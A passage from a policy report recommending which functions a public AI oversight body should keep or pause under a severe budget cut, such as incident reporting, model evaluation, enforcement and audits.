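### What to keep running in a severe cut

A body that lost half its money could keep part of each of the six functions. The choices below are a judgment based on the cases, because no AI body has yet had to make them.

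| Function | Keep | Pause or reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A team that can receive, understand and pass on urgent reports at any hour | Detailed analysis of minor incidents |
| Evaluation | Thorough tests of the most capable models for the gravest dangers | Standard tests of weaker models, and general research |
| Enforcement | A few lawyers and investigators for urgent cases | Minor breaches that can wait |
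| Publication | Short reports of results, and a list of cancelled work | Long reports and events |
| Audit | Developers' duty to keep their safety records | Routine visits to low-risk firms |
| Standards work | Attendance when a committee is about to make an important decision | Other meetings |

Incident reporting should come first because it costs little and can prompt action within hours. At least two people on the team should be able to judge a technical report, so that one resignation does not leave the office receiving reports it cannot assess.

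The evaluation team costs more, but it would be the hardest part to rebuild, and developers might not restore voluntary access after a gap. If it has to cut back, the team should test fewer models before it makes its tests less thorough, because a brief test can be falsely reassuring.

Enforcement staff are on the list because a warning is of little use if nobody can demand documents or stop a release. Pausing audits is safer if companies must keep their records, but it still harms some people. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system this year may get no help until much later, and may never learn why they were rejected.

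If a testing body published a list of the work it had cancelled, legislators and journalists could see the kind of loss that HSE's targets hid. The body could keep individual tests secret and still disclose that it had stopped testing for a whole category of danger.

Governments should choose these posts before a crisis and exempt them from general hiring freezes, because otherwise the skills the body kept would depend on who happened to resign.
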